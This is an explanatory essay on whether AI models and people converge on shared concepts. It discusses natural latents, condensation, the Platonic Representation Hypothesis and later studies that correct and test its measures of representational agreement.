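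An AI that can express the category "green" does not necessarily use it. There are 65,536 possible subsets of 16 hues, and the AI can express all of them equally well, including something like the Himba category *burou* and subsets that no language has a word for. A preference for "green" would have to come from something other than the ability to express it, such as the way human vision groups shades or the need to communicate with few words.

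The same test gives different results for other concepts, depending partly on which observables a researcher chooses:

| Concept | Two observables | Can each one alone reveal it? | Does it explain all they share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Two views of a surface | Yes | Yes |
| "Green" | Two views of a surface | Yes, except for borderline hues | No, they still share the exact hue |
| "Bird" | A feather and a foot from one animal | Usually | No, they still share the species |
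| "Bottle" | The neck and base of a container | Often not from the base | No, they still share size and material |
| "Fair" | Two children's shares of juice | No | No, equal shares still match in amount |

A feather and a foot from the same animal may each show that it is a robin, not just a bird, and a DNA test on either could reveal almost its whole genome. "Bird" is therefore translatable but is not the natural latent for the two parts. Two robins share information about their species, while a robin and a penguin share information about birds in general. There may be natural latents at several levels, so the hypothesis alone is no reason to prefer the basic level that people use.

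The result changes if the observables are two large, random groups of birds. Each group then reveals roughly the same averages and variation, which explain most of what the groups have in common. In the interview, Wentworth describes "fish" this way, as a cluster with a typical shape and known kinds of variation but no exact edge. A whale is near the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals. The more useful grouping depends on whether someone is studying its shape or its genes. Such a cluster resembles a prototype, and it gives us a reason to expect people and models to agree about typical fish even if they classify whales differently.

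The strongest candidate for a natural latent in a single bottle is its position and movement, because any part of a rigid object reveals much about where the rest of it is. This supports the idea that different minds will recognise the bottle as an object, but not that they will call it a bottle instead of a jar. The base may look the same on both, and English, Mandarin and Spanish speakers divide containers into different categories.

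"Fair" fails more completely. Fairness depends on how the two children's amounts compare, so observers can't judge it from one child's glass. Even when they know the division was equal, they can still infer one amount from the other. Observers could treat the entire division as a single observable, but they would then need a second observable that also revealed whether the division was fair.

A defender of the hypothesis can choose people's words as the observables. Two large collections of English text both show which containers English speakers call bottles. This shared convention affects what people write, buy and ask for, so learning it helps a model predict people. A human category can therefore become a natural abstraction because people use it. This is a good reason to expect language models to learn human categories, but it applies equally to the Spanish category *frasco*. It gives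 no reason to expect a model trained only on protein structures to learn either category.

This reply also works less well for "fair", because people use the word in different ways. Wentworth suggests in the interview that a word probably lacks a natural abstraction if people get confused whenever they use it with one another. *Convergence of abstractions* similarly contrasts widely shared concepts such as "cat" and "pain" with "freedom", which people apply differently to the same situation. A model could still learn each group's standard of fairness as a fact about that group.

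### Agreement on predictions and on parts

The theorem assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the two observables. A capable AI might predict protein shapes far better than a biologist, and the theorem as stated would then not apply to those shapes. Wentworth and Lorell reply that agents need to agree only about the observables in question. For example, Newton's mechanics and general relativity make nearly the same predictions in many everyday situations, so concepts that are natural in those situations can carry over from one theory to the other.

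The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose two balls are always together in either the left or the right box. Either ball's position reveals which box they are in. But another agent could describe the same situation by the balls' midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint reveals the box, so "which box" no longer satisfies redundancy.

Wentworth replies that physics favours some divisions over others. Things affect their immediate surroundings first, and an eye or camera usually receives information from particular places, not from arbitrary mixtures of distant ones. This makes two views of a surface a more natural pair than the midpoint and the distance. This argument does not settle every case, because physicists often find the centre of mass and the separation useful. Applying the theorem still requires someone to find a division that both agents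 can use, though one is enough.

Even with agreement on both points, a translatable concept may be hard to read. Suppose an AI stores hue in encrypted form. The encrypted number still determines the hue, so the theorem holds, but researchers without the key might never recover the hue. Information theory measures what a variable determines, however long the calculation takes, so the theorem doesn't rule out translations that are too long to use.

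Wentworth recognises that an agent could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave perfectly. In the interview, he expects training to avoid this because it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the network or the data. That is plausible, and the success of linear probes suggests that networks often store human concepts in accessible ways. But this support comes from how networks are trained and from experiments on them, not from the theorem, which puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

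### How common are natural latents?

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose it rains half the time in each of two towns, and their weather matches on 80% of days. A variable satisfies redundancy only if each town's weather alone is enough to determine it. Only a constant meets that condition here, and a constant cannot explain why the towns' weather usually matches.

One agent could explain the pattern using the first town's weather as its latent variable, and another could use the second town's. They would make identical predictions, but each agent's variable would leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Exact natural latents exist only when each observable determines some shared fact with certainty and the observables are independent given that fact.

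Wentworth and Lorell accept that most interesting cases are approximate. Grouping observations can improve their error limit. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, the limit is poor if each roll counts as a separate observable but much better if the rolls are split into two groups of 500, because many rolls reveal the bias more reliably than one. However, the result then depends on the choice of groups, and the right grouping is less obvious for human concepts than for rolls of a die.

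Other concepts don't fit the framework. For example, "three" is useful to almost any mind, but examining any one of three objects on a table doesn't show that there are three. Wentworth told AXRP that the current theory also can't handle abstract mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, but he expected a later version to include them. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a concept is arbitrary.

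### Will learners find them?

Even where a natural latent exists, a learner may represent something else, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to converge on it. First, a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, because every other such variable determines it, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it to predict one observable from the other. Second, it is the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that has to cope with losing one of its inputs.

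The coloured surface shows when the argument about limited capacity works. If a network must predict which of the 16 hues the second view has, and its channel carries only four bits, it has to encode the exact hue. With ten bits, it can also send irrelevant details about glare. With one bit, it has to divide the hues into two groups. All 6,435 ways of dividing them into equal halves transmit the same amount of information.

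In the one-bit case, natural latents give no reason to choose one half over another. Penalising mistakes between similar hues less would favour groups of neighbouring hues, but this requires a measure of similarity. The hypothesis therefore better explains why minds might share the underlying variable than why they would divide it into the same categories.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies the related question of whether different transducers (mathematical machines that turn one sequence into another) must share internal structure if they implement the same behaviour. It also discusses two proposed reasons for convergence in real networks: training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

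Wentworth's original plan included direct tests of all three claims. Researchers would simulate realistic systems, calculate what information survives at a distance, compare it with human concepts, and train various models to see which abstractions they learned. The ultimate aim was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could find the abstractions in any environment. Two years later, nobody had run a major experiment of this kind, although Wentworth had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject.

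### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a related theory called condensation, which can describe shared concepts at several levels. *Condensation*, a review by Abram Demski, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how to encode information when all of it must be encoded. Condensation favours representations that let someone answer a question by reading only the relevant part. *condensation and relevance* describes it as sorting information into "discrete droplets" rather than mashing it together as compression does.

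*elementary condensation*, an essay that tests the theory on small models, gives a simple example. A coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools. Three words follow, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Each word carries two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Any two words together carry only three bits because they share the topic.

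A representation stores pieces of information and labels each with the words it concerns, which the essay calls its scope. To answer a question about some of the words, someone reads every piece whose scope includes at least one of them. The pieces that concern a word must be enough to reconstruct it. Three ways to store the topic give these costs for a question about the first two words:

| How the topic is stored | Bits read |
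|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 |
| Once, for all three words | 3 |
| Once for words two and three, and again with word one | 4 |

The second representation reaches the minimum for this question and for every other set of words. Eisenstat proves that if two representations have perfect scores, then for any set of observations, the information stored for that set and for all larger sets containing it is the same in both. An approximate version applies to representations with nearly perfect scores.

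The topic in the example is also a natural latent, because it can be inferred from any one of the words and the three words are independent once it is known. A natural latent can serve as the only shared piece in a condensation, but a condensation can also include several shared pieces with different scopes. For photographs of two robins and a penguin, it could store what the robins share separately from what all three birds share. This makes condensation better suited to hierarchies such as "robin", "bird" and "animal".

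A perfect score still requires every observation within a concept's scope to reveal that concept, so the theory has the same difficulty as natural latents when each observation gives only partial evidence. It also combines variables that have the same scope. For two views of a coloured surface, "green" and the exact hue both have those two views as their scope, so the theory would identify the exact hue without identifying "green" as a separate concept.

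The tests in *elementary condensation* show a similar effect. Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding good representations, so the tests compared features from sparse autoencoders, random directions and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories.

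Principal component analysis outperformed a sparse autoencoder on a task in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to recognise that one of 50 words had appeared twice. The shared concept was which word it was, which amounts to about 5.6 bits of information. With only four yes-or-no features available, the sparse autoencoder picked out individual words such as "gym" and "pen", while principal component analysis divided the 50 words into broader groups. Those groups scored better because they conveyed more information about the word, whether or not a person would have a name for them.

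On random passages from the web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing every word separately. The essay points out that real text may share concepts between phrases or sentences rather than between fixed word positions. The choice of observables therefore matters here too.

The essay did not test the agreement theorem itself, but it suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether their concepts agree. Individual features often fail to reappear when training is repeated this way. That would not by itself contradict the theorem, which concerns the total information stored for each set of observations and the larger sets containing it. Two models could pass the test while dividing that information into different features.

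## Whether trained models converge on the same representations

If the world's structure leads many kinds of mind to the same concepts, networks trained on different data should develop similar representations. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2020, the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found edge and curve detectors in several vision models, but called this evidence anecdotal. Edge detectors are also an efficient way to encode almost any photograph, so finding them in many networks is weaker evidence of shared concepts than finding the same "dog" detector would be.

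In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and models that learn from either gradually recover the reality that produced them.

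### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model never receive the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them on Wikipedia photographs paired with captions. For each pair *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the *k* photographs that the vision model places nearest to photograph *i*, and *B*ᵢ the *k* captions that the language model places nearest to caption *i*. With *n* pairs, the score is the average share of neighbours that correspond:

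*s* = (1/*nk*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ|.

The comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbors (*k* = 10). If three of the ten photographs nearest to a robin's photograph have captions among the ten nearest to the robin's caption, the robin scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues first applied this measure to 78 vision models. Those that did well on many tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak models did. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with a vision model's. The highest overlap was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is far above chance, since unrelated models would share about 0.1 out of ten, but more than eight neighbours in ten still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

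They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together or came from random moments. With enough data and capacity, its vectors satisfy

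*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] + constant.

The logarithm measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these values are the same for pictures and words, so both networks learn the same similarities.

An invented example shows why that condition matters. Robins and penguins each appear in 10% of scenes, never together, and ice appears in 20%. Penguins appear with ice in 8% of scenes and robins in 1%. The pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.08/0.02) = 2 for penguins and ice, and log₂(0.01/0.02) = −1 for robins and ice. If captions call both animals "bird", a language model can learn only one value for both, log₂(0.09/0.04) ≈ 1.17, so it cannot match the vision model however large it gets.

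Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions raised agreement. They also found that mapping colours by how often they occur together in images gives roughly the same result as mapping colour words by how often they occur together in text, and that both maps resemble the map of human colour perception.

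### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated networks can look similar by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons this happens more with larger models. Some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even on random data. Researchers also tend to report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

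Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each photograph has the wrong one, and finds the best layer pair again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)),

which is zero for a score no better than the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole tables of similarities, much as representational similarity analysis does. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation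 hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. However, the measure is less global than it looks, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links simply join an item to its nearest neighbour.

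Shi and colleagues also showed that the correction can remove a real trend. For example, a small model might have a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large model has a best score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.22. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.18, so the large model now appears less aligned than the small one. But the large model's threshold may come from a different pair of layers than its best score. If the pair that scored 0.36 has a threshold of 0.10, its corrected score is 0.29, which is higher than the small model's.

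For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. There were only three sizes, so neither number means much alone. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four model families. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

The trend in neighbour overlap is also somewhat uncertain, because it can depend on whether extreme activations are clipped. Huh and colleagues clip them before comparing vectors. In the middle layers of one model family, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. Clipping may well be the right choice, since a few huge activations can dominate every distance, but a claim that all networks are converging shouldn't depend so heavily on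 it.

### Larger collections and newer models

The original comparison across modalities used 1,024 image-text pairs. In a collection that small, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models only because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pairs. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

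The paper's example is a photograph of a car. The two models find different but sensible matches for it in a large collection. The vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce among 15 million pairs. (The paper's figure of about 800 would be right for one million pairs.) But if the representations were the same, they would agree at every level of detail. Comparisons between two vision models or two language models still showed overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not necessarily make the overlap collapse.

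When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in agreement on the nearest ten to scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. Their explanation does not overturn the result, because the two kinds of model still mostly disagree about the closest matches, even though they agree about broad neighbourhoods.

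A second experiment, on ImageNet photographs, gave less clear results. Under representational similarity analysis, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the level between vision models. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, and Koepke and colleagues' figures for the class averages imply about 84%. These numbers give little reason to think the disagreement is concentrated inside classes, although Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how they arrange fine detail.

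Researchers also disagree about whether newer language models continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that agreement levelled off among recent ones when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, it was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on pictures that people had described carefully. It was still 0.59 after a program cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so noisy captions seem to be a bigger problem than short ones. Scores on school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

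Herbst and colleagues also report that, on two sets of well-captioned pictures, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. The 0.3 was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, even though CLIP was built to match pictures with captions. These tests used 1,024 pairs each, so they do not refute the finding about closest matches in large collections.

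### Human data as a common cause

People took the photographs, mostly of things that interested them, and other people described those photographs. The networks may agree because they all learned from how people look and talk. They also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, and that available hardware favours some designs over others.

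Comparing models on captioned photographs can't distinguish this explanation from the Platonic one. If a vision model and a language model both represent robins and gardens similarly, this may be because robins live in gardens, or because people like to photograph and write about them there. Correcting for chance by shuffling the captions doesn't help, because shuffling destroys both kinds of connection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

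In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that representations of common words match more closely across language models than those of rare words, and argue that scarce data leaves noise in the vectors. Scarce data would have this effect whether the models were learning about the world or about the way people write.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review studies of text, images, sound and brain recordings, and accept that these representations share some structure. In one study they describe, a program learned to translate vectors from one text model into another's without any matching examples, and the similarity of its translations to the correct vectors reached 0.92. In another, researchers matched vision and language models by structure alone. They got up to 100% right on one set of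 ten classes, but only 51% when they used the method to classify photographs from ten categories.

Ramidi and Scharp do not accept that the structure shared by trained models' representations must belong to fundamental reality. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons are near pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons do not exist, so the agreement must come from what people say and draw. They also point out that a shared structure could be inaccurate, or accurate but not fundamental.

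A defender of the hypothesis can fairly say that books and drawings are part of the world, so a model of reality should include them. But this reply weakens the hypothesis, because agreement about dragons gives no reason to expect agreement from a system that never encountered human stories.

### An objection from physics

Some critics argue that even physics does not supply one correct set of concepts for models to find. Describing a large system usually requires treating many microscopic arrangements as the same, called coarse-graining, and somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. Suppose two gases fill the two halves of a box and someone removes the partition. An observer who can tell the gases apart finds that they mix and the entropy rises, while an observer who can't finds that nothing has changed. Each description works for the measurements that observer can make.

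Physical theories also hold at particular scales and do not always merge smoothly. For example, two crossing beams of light form bright and dark bands. At shorter wavelengths the bands get narrower but no fainter, so the even brightness that a theory of straight rays predicts appears only after averaging over them. The critics infer that a system with access to several scales might end up with a patchwork of concepts instead of a single representation.

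Defenders of convergence answer that models trained on broader data should agree more. A model trained only on holiday photographs could represent them in many ways, but one that also had to handle satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would have fewer options. Critics reply that people designed the instruments that produce this data, chose their resolution and decided where to point them. Adding more such data enlarges the sample, but the sample is still limited to what people can measure and care about.

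The objection is strong against the claim that there is a single final representation, but weaker against the claim that models will agree, because two systems could learn the same patchwork. Observers with the same instruments will also agree about whether the gases mixed. The physics does undermine the inference from "these models agree" to "any capable mind would agree", especially for a mind with different senses and tasks. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it, such as through differences in heat for a tick or echoes for a bat.

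### Agreement with one another and with people

Models could converge on representations that people don't share. In Lampinen and Greff's example of the fox, the starfish and the cat, most vision models agree with one another but not with people. More agreement like this would support the universality hypothesis but count against the claim that training leads to human concepts.

Partial agreement with people doesn't guarantee agreement between models either. Suppose the similarity tables of two models have correlations *a* and *b* with the human table. The correlation between the models can be as low as

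*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If two models each correlate with people at 0.6, their correlation with each other can be as low as 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they may have captured quite different parts of what people know. If each correlates with people at 0.9, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, and two models that matched people perfectly would be identical. VGG-16 correlates with people at 0.55, so another model that does equally well need not agree with it at all.

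Human concepts can also be decoded from models with dissimilar representations. A linear probe might find "bird" both in a network that groups animals by habitat and in one that groups them by size.

Comparisons with brains often conflate these questions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions from the Platonic hypothesis, including that larger models and those trained on more kinds of task should correspond better to brain activity. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, confirmed the prediction about size for versions of the vision model DINOv3. The gain was small, with the average correlation between predicted and measured activity rising from 0.096 to 0.107 as the network grew about fiftyfold. They predicted the activity using a fitted linear map, so this tests readability.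 It also can't rule out the shared-data explanation, because the networks were trained on many images of the ordinary human surroundings familiar to the volunteers.

### Training on something other than human data

Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of one network from scratch on different kinds of images, using ten million ordinary photographs for one, ten million satellite images for another and ten million microscope images of cells for the third. They report that the type of image had a separate effect on how closely a model resembled the brain, and that the largest models trained on the most human-centred pictures resembled it most.

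That supports a role for human data, but the comparison was uneven because the volunteers in the scanner looked at everyday scenes and objects. A network that had seen only cells would do badly on a picture of a kitchen even if cells and kitchens shared some deep structure. Comparing the three networks with one another on all three kinds of image would test convergence more directly.

Other results bear on the question less directly:

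- *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a version trained on web photographs was "very competitive" on satellite-image tasks. Its features evidently transfer, but a network that began with satellite images might have formed different ones.
- Ramidi and Scharp describe a study that compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with a language model's descriptions of the same places. The typical similarity was about 0.60, after a procedure that fits both sets of vectors to each other. The descriptions also drew on human writing.
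- The human chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero, which saw no human games, are good evidence that some human concepts don't require human examples, at least in a game that people invented.
- *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among systems that learned to predict the same environment, with limits that depended on their architecture. If so, the environment alone does not fix the representation.

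A sharper test would use two instruments that record the same things in ways unlike human sight or speech. One network might learn from radar measurements of many places and another from their soil chemistry, or one from whale calls and another from the whales' movements. The networks should have different designs and no training on which records belong together. As both get better at prediction, their neighbour overlap should rise above that of untrained networks if the world's structure drives convergence, but stay close to that level if human photographs and text are responsible. Measuring the overlap at several scales would show whether any agreement goes beyond broad groups, such as forest and desert.

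Even if the radar and soil networks clearly agreed on how to group places, they might be using a grouping that no person has ever used. To learn whether it matches human categories, the researchers would also have to ask people which places are alike, preferably people who know those places well.
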